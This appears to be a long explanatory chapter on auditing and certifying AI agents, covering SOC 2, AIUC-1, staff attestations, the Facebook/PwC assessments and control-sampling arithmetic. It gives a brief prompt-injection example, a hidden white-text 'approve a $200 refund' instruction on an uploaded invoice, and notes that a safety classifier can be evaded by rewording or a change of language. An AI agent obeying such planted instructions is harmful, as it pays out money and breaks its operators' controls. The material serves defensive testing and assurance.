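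A second draft, reported on 17 November in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026), covers the criteria for describing the system. This draft could matter as much as the first for AI, because the examination does not cover an agent that managers leave out of the description.

The AICPA (2026) announced in February that it is also revising the general standards for examinations. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the drafts include stronger provisions on evidence and risk assessment, and that the AICPA had issued no final standard by 22 August. The proposed effective date is 15 June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. These changes would affect how accountants carry out a SOC 2 examination, whatever criteria they use.

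### How two clean reports can differ

Suppose Tarnwick has a competitor, Calder Reply, that also sells a refund agent. Each company has a Type 2 report for the same year, with a clean opinion and no exceptions. A purchasing department could easily treat the two companies as equal.

Tarnwick's control under CC8.1 covers the model, its instructions and its code, and the company's accountant sampled changes to all three. Calder Reply's control covers only code. Its support staff edit the agent's instructions in an online dashboard, and the company treats these edits as ordinary content updates. Calder Reply's accountant sampled code changes, found an approval for each, and accepted a password on the dashboard as enough protection for the rest. So nobody checked whether a new refund instruction had passed a test before it reached customers.

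The criterion leaves room for judgement, so a stricter accountant might have objected that the instructions control the agent's behaviour as much as the code does. Each company also designs its own controls, and Sikich contrasts SOC 2 with standardised frameworks because each report is customised to the organisation. A customer could see the difference between the two companies by looking for the words "model", "instructions" and "evaluation" in their tables of controls.

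The companies may also have chosen different categories. If Tarnwick added processing integrity and Calder Reply did not, only Tarnwick's accountant had to consider whether refunds were accurate.

### What AIUC-1 adds

An accountant can complete a SOC 2 examination without sending the agent any messages. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents owned by a private firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), includes tests of what agents do. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant can test a control against prompt manipulation if the company lists one, but the company can leave it out. Zeltser, a security specialist, therefore slightly overstates the difference when arguing that SOC 2 does not cover the agent-specific risks AIUC-1 targets.

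The requirements fall under six principles, which the audit firm Schellman (2026) lists as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. For Tarnwick's agent, data and privacy would include whether one customer can get it to reveal another's invoices, and reliability would include whether it invents refund rules. Accountability is harder to test by talking to the agent, because it concerns matters such as who at Tarnwick must act when a refund goes wrong. An auditor would look for that in documents and interviews.

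Certification therefore combines audit evidence with technical tests. Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes detailed reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Schellman, AIUC's tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios, or deliberate attempts to make an agent fail, based on real incidents. One common type is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. At Tarnwick, a tester could upload an invoice with "approve a $200 refund" in white text on a white background and see whether the agent pays.

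Testing occurs every quarter, more often than ISO/IEC 42001's annual surveillance audits, but Tarnwick would still release about 60 untested versions between rounds. Tarnwick could close part of that gap by running similar tests itself before each release.

AI Era's *AIUC-1* quotes AIUC's website as saying that the company formally updates the standard each quarter. Frequent updates let AIUC add attacks that criminals have only just discovered, but they also make certificates harder to compare, because an agent certified in January may have met different requirements from one certified in October. Along with the certificate, customers need to know the version of the standard and the date of the latest tests.

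### A certified product and its public results

In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced AIUC-1 certification for aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), unsafe content, prompt injection and conversations in high-risk subject areas. KPMG's announcement gives no pass rates. The trade publication CFO Dive reports that, according to KPMG, the testing identified no critical or major vulnerabilities.

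That is useful to know, but a reader still can't tell how many tests the platform failed, how serious a flaw had to be to count as "major", or whether KPMG fixed any lesser ones. The number of tests is weak evidence on its own, because 900 tests could be 900 different attacks or 30 attacks in 30 wordings each. AI Era reports that the software company UiPath's certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios, but this does not show that UiPath's agents are safer than KPMG's. A prospective customer would learn more from a list of the failures, grouped by type, that states which version was tested.

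The certificate covers only aIQ Capture. Other certified products include the coding tool Cursor and the legal assistant Harvey. Several companies have announced that they were the first in their field to be certified, but this does not show how well their agents did in the tests. Fieldguide (2026) made the claim for AI platforms in audit and advisory, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in November that BlackLine had made it for "agentic financial operations".

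### The joint offering with SOC 2

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering on 19 October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents.

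The combination makes sense because each part covers a weakness in the other. AIUC-1 tests could establish that Tarnwick's agent resisted a set of attacks in October, but that result would be much less useful if any engineer could rewrite the agent's instructions in November without approval. A SOC 2 examination can test the controls that prevent unapproved changes. But even perfect approval records don't show that the approved agent will refuse to pay a forged invoice.

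A customer would still have to compare what the two parts cover and for how long, because Tarnwick's SOC 2 report might cover its whole platform for a year, while the AIUC-1 tests covered one agent over a few weeks. The customer should also check whether the accountant's opinion extends to the results of the technical tests. If it does not, the accounting firm's involvement adds no assurance about how the agent behaves.

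### A certifier that also sells insurance

AIUC offers insurance for AI agents as well as certification and auditing. The argument for combining them is that AIUC would lose money on claims if it certified careless companies and then insured them. It could also learn from claims which failures happen in practice and use that to write better tests. Fire insurers had similar motives when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, in the 1890s.

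AIUC may have a conflict of interest because it has many roles and sells more than one product. It owns the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. According to Zeltser, it also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on separate accreditation bodies. An auditor who thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to raise this with the company that authorises its work. AIUC also has a commercial reason to keep certification attainable, since a company that fails may buy neither a certificate nor an insurance policy. Outside opinions come from a consortium of more than 250 security leaders at large companies, which helps shape the standard. But when KPMG announced its AIUC certificate, it said it would join the consortium, so some of those opinions come from AIUC's customers.

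The insurance argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. An insurer can pass much of its risk to other insurers, cap its payments or exclude the most likely failures. It also has no direct reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim. If Tarnwick's agent wrongly refused $30 refunds to thousands of people, few of them would sue, and AIUC might pay nothing. To judge how much weight to give the insurance, a customer can ask whether AIUC has insured the agent, for how much, and with which exclusions.

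## Periodic signed attestations by staff, vendors and executives

Every SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate relies on managers who vouch for work they rarely see. Tarnwick's chief executive signs an assertion about 240 releases without having approved any of them. A careful chief executive first asks the people who run the controls for written statements. Companies usually collect these statements every quarter or every year.

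### How a round runs

Suppose Tarnwick holds a round of attestations in July to cover April to June. The compliance manager first lists who must sign. The payroll list has 120 employees but leaves out contractors, two of whom can edit the agent's instructions, so the manager also checks who has an account on the release software.

Each person receives a statement suited to their job, with the period and the policy version already filled in. The round opens on 1 July and closes on 15 July, with two reminders in between. On 16 July the names of people who haven't answered go to their managers, and a week later to the chief executive. Anyone who still hasn't answered by the end of the month loses access to the release software.

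The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar rule on Facebook in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Outside app developers that receive users' data must certify every year that they comply with Facebook's terms. A developer that misses the certification has at most 30 days to submit it before Facebook must cut off its access.

The form also needs a place to declare exceptions. If the only button reads "I confirm", an engineer who knows of a way around the release software has to lie or miss the deadline. Someone must follow up each declared exception, and staff will soon stop declaring them if doing so mainly earns them a reprimand. If 120 people declare no exceptions in a quarter, there may have been none, or most of them may have clicked the button without reading the statement.

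For each attestation, Tarnwick keeps the exact wording, the policy version, the signer's login, the time, and any exceptions with their outcome. Without the wording, a spreadsheet of 120 ticks is almost useless because nobody can tell what the signers agreed to. A 100% completion rate mostly reflects how persistently the compliance manager followed up with people.

### Staff and control owners

The most common staff attestation is some version of "I have read the AI use policy". It gives Tarnwick proof that it told the employee about the policy, but little proof that the employee read it. The FTC's order requires less of Facebook's directors, officers and relevant employees. They sign only to acknowledge that they received a copy of the order, which every signer knows to be true.

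A stronger statement asks for facts that Tarnwick can check:

> I received version 4 of the AI use policy on 1 July. Between 1 April and 30 June I used these AI tools for work: ____. I entered customers' billing data into these tools: ____.

Tarnwick can compare the answers with its network logs and software bills. The form takes longer to fill in, so the company might reserve it for staff who handle billing data.

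The difference matters more for control owners, the people responsible for making particular controls work. In July, Tarnwick's release manager could have signed "the release control operated effectively in the second quarter" in good faith. The statement would have been wrong because of version 6.13, whose mismatched evaluation report nobody noticed until the certification audit in September. A strong statement names the system, the period, the records and the known exceptions:

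> Between 1 April and 30 June, 60 new versions of the billing agent went live, according to the cloud host's log. On 3 July I compared each one with its evaluation report and approval in the release software. Fifty-nine matched, but version 6.13 went live with the report for version 6.12. I know of no other exceptions.

To write this honestly, the manager would have had to compare all 60 releases, and would have found the mistake two months before the auditor did. An auditor can also repeat the comparison. But the manager is reporting on their own work, so someone else should check at least a few of the 59 matches.

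### Vendors

Tarnwick sends its model supplier a questionnaire once a year. "Do you test your models before release?" is a poor question, since any supplier can answer yes. Tarnwick would learn more by asking for the date and results of the last evaluation of the model version it uses, and for notice of any change since. The person who answers may work in sales and know little about testing, so Tarnwick should also ask who supplied each answer. If a very large supplier ignores the questions and sends a standard document, as may happen, Tarnwick should record which questions remain open and decide whether it can answer them with its own tests.

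If the contract makes the answers part of the agreement, Tarnwick can claim for breach when one is wrong, but compensation does not prevent a bad refund. The FTC's order requires Facebook to check developers as well as obtain their certifications. Facebook must monitor them through manual reviews and automated scans, and carry out audits, assessments or other tests at least once a year.

Until this year, the US government required attestations from its software suppliers. In 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain statements from vendors that they had followed government guidance on secure development, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The government's cybersecurity agency wrote a common form and set up a central store for the signed copies.

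OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still use the form and may also write contracts that entitle them to a list of a software product's components. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) adds that the administration had already dropped a plan to put collection of the form into federal procurement rules. CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* quotes a former Biden administration official who called the withdrawal a "major policy step back" on cybersecurity.

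Vought has a point, because a vendor could sign the form without improving its software. But the memo does not require independent tests in place of the form, so an agency that drops the form and adds no checks of its own will have less evidence than before.

### Executives who certify upward

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to certify its quarterly and annual reports, including statements about its controls. They cannot check every account themselves, so many collect "sub-certifications" from the managers below them, who may in turn collect statements from their own staff.

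The FTC's order requires Facebook's chief executive to certify, within 45 days of the end of each quarter, that the company's privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects. The chief executive may rely only on personal knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, and summaries of privacy reviews and serious incidents. This gives an honest chief executive some protection if a subordinate's statement turns out to be false.

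At Tarnwick, the release manager would report 59 matches and one exception to the head of engineering. The head of engineering might tell the chief executive about "one minor documentation issue", and the chief executive might sign a statement that the controls operated in all material respects. The customer would see three levels of management behind the claim, but only the release manager would have looked at the records. The other two signatures add responsibility but no new evidence that the control operated. Tarnwick could preserve the detail by requiring each manager to pass on every declared exception in its original words.

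Errors also accumulate across a company. If the chief executive relies on twelve sub-certifications, and each independently has a 95% chance of being accurate, the chance that all twelve are accurate is only about 54%. The chief executive should have someone test a few of them each quarter, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong.

### What a signature proves

Signatures are good evidence of notice and responsibility. If a Tarnwick engineer pastes customers' billing data into a public chatbot in August, the policy acknowledgment from July makes it hard for the engineer to plead ignorance and gives Tarnwick grounds for discipline. If the release manager had signed for 60 matches without looking, Tarnwick could act on the false statement even if version 6.13 had harmed nobody.

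Signed attestations are poor evidence that the attested act took place, so auditors rank them low among their sources of evidence. A declared exception deserves more trust than a statement that reports none, because a manager has little reason to invent a failure. Auditors should therefore read the exceptions first.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

Attestations would be more valuable if signing changed how people behave. In a 2012 paper, five researchers suggested that it could if the signature came at the top of the form. Their largest study covered 13,488 policies at a US car insurer. Customers who promised honesty before giving their mileage reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the end. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty, since drivers have a reason to understate their mileage. Governments began to try the idea on their own forms.

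*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies that failed to reproduce the result. The 5,794 participants could earn more by overstating how well they had done at a task, and moving the signature to the top made no detectable difference. The sixth study repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101 and found almost no effect, where the original had found a large one. All five original researchers co-wrote the paper.

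The replication team also published the insurance data, so outsiders could examine them. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks research in behavioural science, presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Mileages were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with as many people driving 40,000 miles as 1,000, and none were higher. Customers had often rounded their earlier readings, but the new ones showed no sign of rounding. Half the rows looked like copies of the other half with small random numbers added. Data Colada could not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper that year, and in 2023 Data Colada's *Clusterfake* also presented evidence of fraud in one of the paper's laboratory studies.

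These replications compared two places for a signature, so they provide much less evidence about whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues make no claim about that, but they mention two experiments, one of them from the discredited paper, that found no difference between signing at the bottom, where most company forms put the signature, and not signing at all.

The evidence is better for oaths that people take before they act. Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who played a tax game for money. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so a compliance manager probably can't pick a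 good wording by instinct.

This game is very different from Tarnwick's July round. The players took the oath just before they had the chance to cheat, whereas a control owner signs after the quarter has ended. The releases have already happened by then, so the signature could at best make the report more honest. A promise on the approval screen just before each release would be closer to the experiment, though approvers might stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

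### PwC's assessments of Facebook

An outside firm's clean opinion of Facebook's privacy programme gave the public false comfort. After accusing Facebook of deceiving users about how much of their information outside apps could access, the FTC finalised an order in 2012 requiring the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. According to the Daily Herald, Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

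The first assessment covered August 2012 to February 2013. In its cover letter to the FTC, Facebook (2013) welcomed the conclusion that the programme had operated effectively. After the second assessment, FTC staff had to write to ask how it had treated companies Facebook had bought during the period. PwC and Facebook each explained this in a reply released in 2018.

The third assessment ran from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. CBS News reported that Facebook's executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misappropriated users' data. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, says 87 million people were affected. Most of the harvesting happened before the assessment period, but Facebook discovered it and responded during the period. The response relied on an attestation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief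 executive, wrote in March 2018 that the company had made Cambridge Analytica certify that it had deleted the data. Press reports that month suggested that some of the data had not been deleted.

PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) noted that more than half of the report's 54 pages were fully redacted, and that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. Either PwC lacked a very important fact, or it knew and still gave a clean opinion for reasons that readers of the public version could not see.

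PwC's opinion, as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, ends with the words "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that Facebook's managers had written the criteria PwC used to judge the programme. Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, calls such assessments potentially circular and borrows a comparison with an athlete who designs the high-jump bar and then clears it. Facebook and Google could have used the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles, but both chose their own lists.

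Gray also found no sign in the public versions that the assessors had traced where users' data went, or compared the companies' many public promises about privacy with their conduct. A "test" in such a report may be only an interview in which employees repeat the assertion. Gray could read only these redacted versions, which show that management set the criteria but not how much of PwC's evidence came from management's statements and how much from PwC's own tests.

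The FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook in July 2019 and issued the revised order in April 2020, with two commissioners dissenting. The assessor may no longer base any finding "primarily on assertions or attestations" by management, and must sign a statement confirming this. The assessor must also identify gaps in the programme, list the evidence behind each conclusion and explain why that evidence is enough. The order specifies much of what the programme must contain, so Facebook's managers have less freedom to set an easy standard.

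Facebook must also disclose all material facts to the assessor. If it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Facebook still selects the assessor, but an FTC official and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice. The assessor meets with that committee every quarter, partly without management present.

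The same order that limits the assessor's use of management's statements also requires the chief executive to sign a certification every quarter. Its purpose is to assign responsibility rather than to provide evidence. The FTC (2019) explained that a false certification would expose Zuckerberg and the compliance officers to personal civil and criminal penalties.

The first assessment under the new order covered six months. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) described it on Facebook's behalf as an objective view of the programme and only the first step in a long process. In May 2023 the FTC disclosed that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses.

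## How controls are tested and how many samples are enough

An assessor who may not rely mainly on managers' statements has to test the controls directly, even when results are good. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a year without customer complaints about wrong refunds would not show that Tarnwick's approval control worked, because its engineers may have been careful or lucky.

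### Four ways to test one control

The auditor first decides what counts as an exception. GAO (2026), in the June edition of its financial audit manual, tells auditors to define exceptions as specific steps that staff did not follow. For Tarnwick, an exception could be a release whose evaluation report is missing, late, below the pass mark or for another version, or whose approval is missing, late or from someone without authority to give it. "Inadequate testing" would be too vague a definition.

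Inquiry works best when the auditor asks questions that the release manager can't answer by reciting the policy, such as when they last refused a change, or what happens if an evaluation fails on a Friday evening and a customer is waiting for the fix. The answers are weak evidence by themselves, but they may reveal an emergency process that bypasses the release software, and the auditor can then test that process.

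In an observation test, the auditor watches an approver handle a release request. This can reveal that the approver clicks "approve" without opening the evaluation report, which the approval record would not show. But the auditor sees only one release, handled by someone who knows about the audit.

In an inspection, the auditor reads the evaluation report and the approval for each sampled release and checks the names and dates. An auditor who only confirmed that a report existed would have passed version 6.13 despite the mismatch.

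In re-performance, the auditor repeats the approver's checks instead of relying on the approval. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which AS 2201 replaced, gives an example in which a clerk initials invoices after matching them to orders and deliveries. The clerk may have initialled some without reading them, so the auditor repeats the matching for 25 payments.

Tarnwick's auditor could also rerun the evaluation on the version that customers received. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a score of 96% might come back as 95%. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand how large a difference would count as an exception. This test may be impossible at year-end if the model supplier has withdrawn the old model.

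### Checking that the list is complete

The auditor needs a full list of changes before choosing any to test. This list is the population, and a sample supports a conclusion only about the changes on the list.

A list of approvals would leave out any unapproved release. In *SOC 2 Challenges*, Moschella gives a similar example about closing the accounts of employees who leave. A list from the IT ticketing system omits any departing employee for whom nobody opened a ticket, so the auditor should use payroll records. For software changes, Moschella recommends a list generated as close to deployment as possible, in a log that the people who deploy cannot alter.

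At Tarnwick, the auditor would match the host's deployment log with the approval tickets by version number. Suppose the log shows 240 releases for the year and there are 240 tickets, but only 236 match. Four releases have no ticket, and four tickets are for versions that Tarnwick approved and then abandoned. Comparing only the totals would miss this. The auditor would record the four releases without tickets as exceptions before any sampling begins.

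The auditor also checks how Tarnwick produced each list. In one of Moschella's examples, the audit covers a full calendar year but someone has set the report to stop at 31 October. The auditor can catch this error from a screenshot of the settings.

The host's log may also omit the model supplier's updates and edits to the agent's instructions, so the auditor has to identify each way the agent can be changed and obtain a log for it.

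Tarnwick also changed the control during the year. Until the autumn, approvers had to notice a mismatched report, but now the software rejects it. A single sample from the whole year would mix the two versions of the control, and good results from the later months could hide failures in the earlier ones. Taking a separate sample for each version would avoid this but would take more work.

### The arithmetic of a clean sample

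Suppose the control fails for a share *p* of all changes. The probability that it worked for a randomly picked change is 1 − *p*, and the probability that a random sample of *n* changes contains no exceptions is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The auditor chooses a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate that would still be acceptable. If the control failed that often, a clean sample should be unlikely. At 95% confidence, its probability must be no more than 5%:

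(1 − tolerable rate)^*n* ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample that meets this condition:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate), rounded up

For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the required sample size is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 changes. The table gives the sample sizes for other confidence levels and tolerable rates, assuming the auditor finds no exceptions.

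| Confidence | Tolerable rate 10% | Tolerable rate 5% | Tolerable rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 32 | 161 |
| 90% | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 95% | 29 | 59 | 299 |

Official guidance gives similar figures. GAO uses 45 items for 90% confidence and a 5% rate, and 58 items where the formula gives 59. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, allows an auditor who finds no exceptions in 60 items to conclude that the risk of a true exception rate above 5% is acceptably low.

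Many auditors test only 25 items. Solving the same equation for the rate shows what a clean sample of that size supports:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/*n*) = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

For Tarnwick, 11.3% of 240 is about 27 changes. The formula assumes a very large population, but Tarnwick's is small. Each sound change the auditor removes leaves a higher proportion of bad ones among the rest, so a clean sample is slightly stronger evidence than the formula suggests. An exact calculation lowers the bound from 27 bad changes to 25, and the sample needed for a 5% rate from 59 to 52. GAO considers this correction generally small unless the sample is more than a tenth of the population.

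Each version of Tarnwick's agent is live for about one working day, so even with a clean sample of 25, customers could still have used improperly approved versions for five working weeks of the year.

A random sample is also likely to miss a rare but serious problem. If one of the 240 changes contained a dangerous refund instruction, a random sample of 25 would have about a 10% chance of including it, and a sample of 59 about a 25% chance. When auditors test account balances, the PCAOB has them individually examine any items for which the risk of relying on a sample is not justified. Tarnwick's auditor could likewise read every change to the refund limit and sample the rest.

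### What one exception does

One exception weakens the conclusion. In a sample of 59, it raises the upper bound at 95% confidence from 5% to 7.8%. In a sample of 25 from Tarnwick's 240 changes, it raises the number of bad changes the auditor cannot rule out from 25 to 40. An auditor who wants to allow for exceptions has to plan a larger sample from the start. To support a 5% rate at 90% confidence, GAO's manual requires 45 items with no exceptions, 78 with one or 105 with two.

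Many auditors begin with a small sample and extend it if they find a problem. Linford & Co, a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, gives the example of a company with 389 employees who must all attend security training. The auditor tests 25 employees, extends the sample to 40 after one exception and to 60 after a second, and concludes after a third that the control is not operating effectively.

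This saves work, but it gives a bad control more chances to pass. A control that fails 10% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing a single test of 25 items with no exceptions allowed, and about a 12% chance with both extensions. GAO tells its auditors not to use the standard table to judge a failed sample that they have enlarged, and generally expects them to consult a sampling specialist before enlarging one.

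The largest accounting firms disagree about whether to extend a sample after finding a deviation. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the Big Four and two other international firms. Two firms said that auditors could double the sample and accept the control if they found no more deviations. Another said it rarely extends a sample because "it is likely that we will continue to discover deviations".

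The cause of an exception can matter more than how many there are. The certification auditor found only one mismatched report, but it resulted from a design flaw in the release software that could have affected any release. It would be more worrying if an engineer had deliberately attached an old report to hide a failed evaluation, because the auditor would then have to ask what else that engineer had hidden.

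If Tarnwick cannot find the evaluation report for a sampled release, the auditor usually counts that release as an exception, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing unfavorable records.

### Why auditors often choose 25

The auditor must use judgement to choose a confidence level and a tolerable rate before the formula can give an exact sample size. The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed used confidence levels from 60% to 95% and tolerable rates from 5% to 10%, and they usually planned for no exceptions. The researchers calculated typical sample sizes of 22 to 59. A confidence level of 90% and a tolerable rate of 9% would give a sample of 25, but few people would choose 9% for its own sake, so the use of 25 probably owes at least as much to custom as to the formula.

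Custom also affects how auditors pick items. The formula assumes random selection, but five of the six firms allowed "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias. Only one of the five said it required larger samples when auditors selected items this way.

Custom influences sample sizes most for controls that operate only a few times a year. For a monthly control, Linford & Co tests three months and treats any exception as a failure. Even if all three months are clean, the auditor cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that staff skipped the control in six of the twelve months. Many AI governance controls operate this rarely. For a quarterly access review, an auditor could test all four quarters.

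Financial auditors can accept a tolerable rate of 5% or 10% partly because they also test the accounts directly, and the PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. However, an accountant who tests Tarnwick's release control might never check a refund. A bad release can also affect every customer who uses the agent that day, whereas an unapproved invoice usually affects one payment. Tarnwick's customers therefore have good reason to want a lower tolerable rate. At 1%, the formula gives a sample of 299 changes, more than the 240 Tarnwick makes in a year, and even the exact calculation requires testing most of the 240.

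It is often best to test everything. FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* explains that auditors sample controls because testing every occurrence would be impractical. That is true of paper invoices, but a short script could compare version numbers, scores and dates for all 240 releases in seconds. The auditor could use the time saved for questions of judgement, such as whether an evaluation was suitable for the change. Full coverage does not make up for a badly chosen test, however, because a script that only confirmed that each release had a report would still pass version 6.13.

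### Why auditors may test an automated control only once

Auditors usually test far fewer operations of an automated control than of a manual one, because a program applies the same rules every time, while an employee might be careless on some days. In another example from the PCAOB's old standard, a program matches customers' payments to their accounts, and an employee follows up the payments it cannot match. The auditor traces one item through the program but repeats the employee's work for 25 daily reports.

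This reasoning depends on the program staying the same. In the example, the auditor compares the dates of the program files with the installation date and tests the controls over who can change them. Under AS 2201, an auditor who has tested an automated control once may rely on it in later years without repeating the test. To do so, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations. After a while, the auditor should test the control itself again.

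At Tarnwick, the auditor could try to release a version with no report, one with an old report, one with a failing score and one that its own author approved. If the software blocks all four, the auditor has good evidence about every release made under the same rules. The auditor then checks who can change those rules.

The settings need as much attention as the code. If someone lowered the pass mark from 95% to 80%, the software would still work as its developers intended, but it would let weaker versions through. Moss Adams' *Unlocking Audit Success* (2025) recommends different tests for built-in and configurable controls. The auditor might review the code of a built-in control or prove that the control works, but focus on roles and permissions for a configurable one.

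### When the control is itself a model

Suppose Tarnwick adds a classifier, a model that reads each reply from the agent and blocks any that reveal another customer's data. The auditor sends it a reply containing someone else's invoice, and the classifier blocks it. That is weak evidence that it will block the next reply, which might contain the same data in a different wording or language. The auditor can't check the classifier's coverage by reading a rule, as they can with the release software, whose rule covers every version number.

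A classifier is software with a version number and a change log, so the auditor should check that nobody has replaced it without approval. But its performance can get worse even if its file stays the same, because customers start to ask about new products or attackers find new tricks. The PCAOB recognises a similar problem in ordinary software, giving the example of a control that assumes every amount is positive and stops working when negative amounts appear. With a classifier, the auditor usually doesn't know all the assumptions.

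Tarnwick therefore needs a labelled test set, meaning replies that people have marked as acceptable or not. Suppose it contains 300 replies that the classifier should block and 3,000 that it should let through. The classifier misses 12 of the 300, a miss rate of 4%, and wrongly blocks 60 of the 3,000, a false alarm rate of 2%. Tarnwick must set limits for both rates before running the test, since otherwise no result could count as a failure.

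The auditor can run the classifier on the test set independently and ask a specialist to relabel some of the replies. The auditor should also ask whether the developers used the same replies to tune the classifier. If they did, it will probably score better on the test set than it performs with customers. The sampling arithmetic applies to test sets too, but only for replies similar to those in the set.

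Tarnwick should repeat the test after every change to the classifier or its threshold, the score at which it blocks a reply. A change to the agent can also require a new test, because the new version may phrase its replies in ways the classifier handles badly. Between changes, staff should read a random sample of the live replies that the classifier let through, to look for any it should have blocked. The auditor can then follow a familiar procedure and match the list of changes to the list of retests.

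Even low error rates can cause trouble in practice. Suppose the agent sends 100,000 replies a month and 100 of them reveal someone's data. At the rates above, the classifier blocks 96 of those and lets four through, but it also blocks about 2,000 harmless replies. An employee who checks the blocked replies will find that about 19 out of 20 are harmless, and may soon start to release them without reading them.

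### Telling real review from automatic approval

Human review is also a control. The Tarnwick employee who approved 3,000 refunds in a row had an override rate of zero, but that alone doesn't show whether the employee read them. The auditor picks 100 of the approved refunds at random and decides each one independently. If four are wrong, about 120 of the 3,000 are probably wrong, and the reviewer caught none of them. If all 100 are right, the auditor knows that the agent is fairly accurate, but not whether the reviewer would catch a mistake.

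The time a reviewer spends on each case is another clue. If the auditor needs about a minute to check a refund properly and the reviewer typically takes four seconds, the reviewer almost certainly isn't reading the invoices. A long review time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read them, because the reviewer may have opened the case and then done something else. The auditor can also compare easy and hard cases, since someone who is actually reviewing them should take longer on a disputed contract than on an obvious double charge.

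Seeded errors are the most direct test. With management's permission, the auditor puts 20 wrong refunds into the queue and makes sure Tarnwick cannot pay them. If the reviewer catches 14, the review stops roughly 70% of such errors. If the reviewer catches all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is at least 86%. The errors must look like ones the agent would make, and the reviewer must not know when the test is happening. Tarnwick could seed a few errors itself every week, which would also give the auditor a year of results.

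The auditor should also look at the review screen. If an approval takes one click but an override requires a written explanation and a manager's signature, the company has made it hard for the reviewer to disagree with the agent.

### How many organisations test their AI policies

Surveys suggest that far more organisations have an AI policy than test whether it works. EY (2026) concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that companies' processes and controls are not keeping pace with their use of AI. The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% acknowledged that their company had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. In addition, 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems,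 so an auditor at such a company could not obtain a complete list of agents to test.

According to Neely, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells assurance services, so it benefits from this result, and companies may have reviewed their riskiest deployments first. The figure is still a good reason to doubt untested policies.

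O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, puts the share of enterprises that are actually ready at 27%, though that figure depends heavily on how "ready" is defined. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, writes that internal audit often finds AI errors only after they have reached the board, a regulator or the public.

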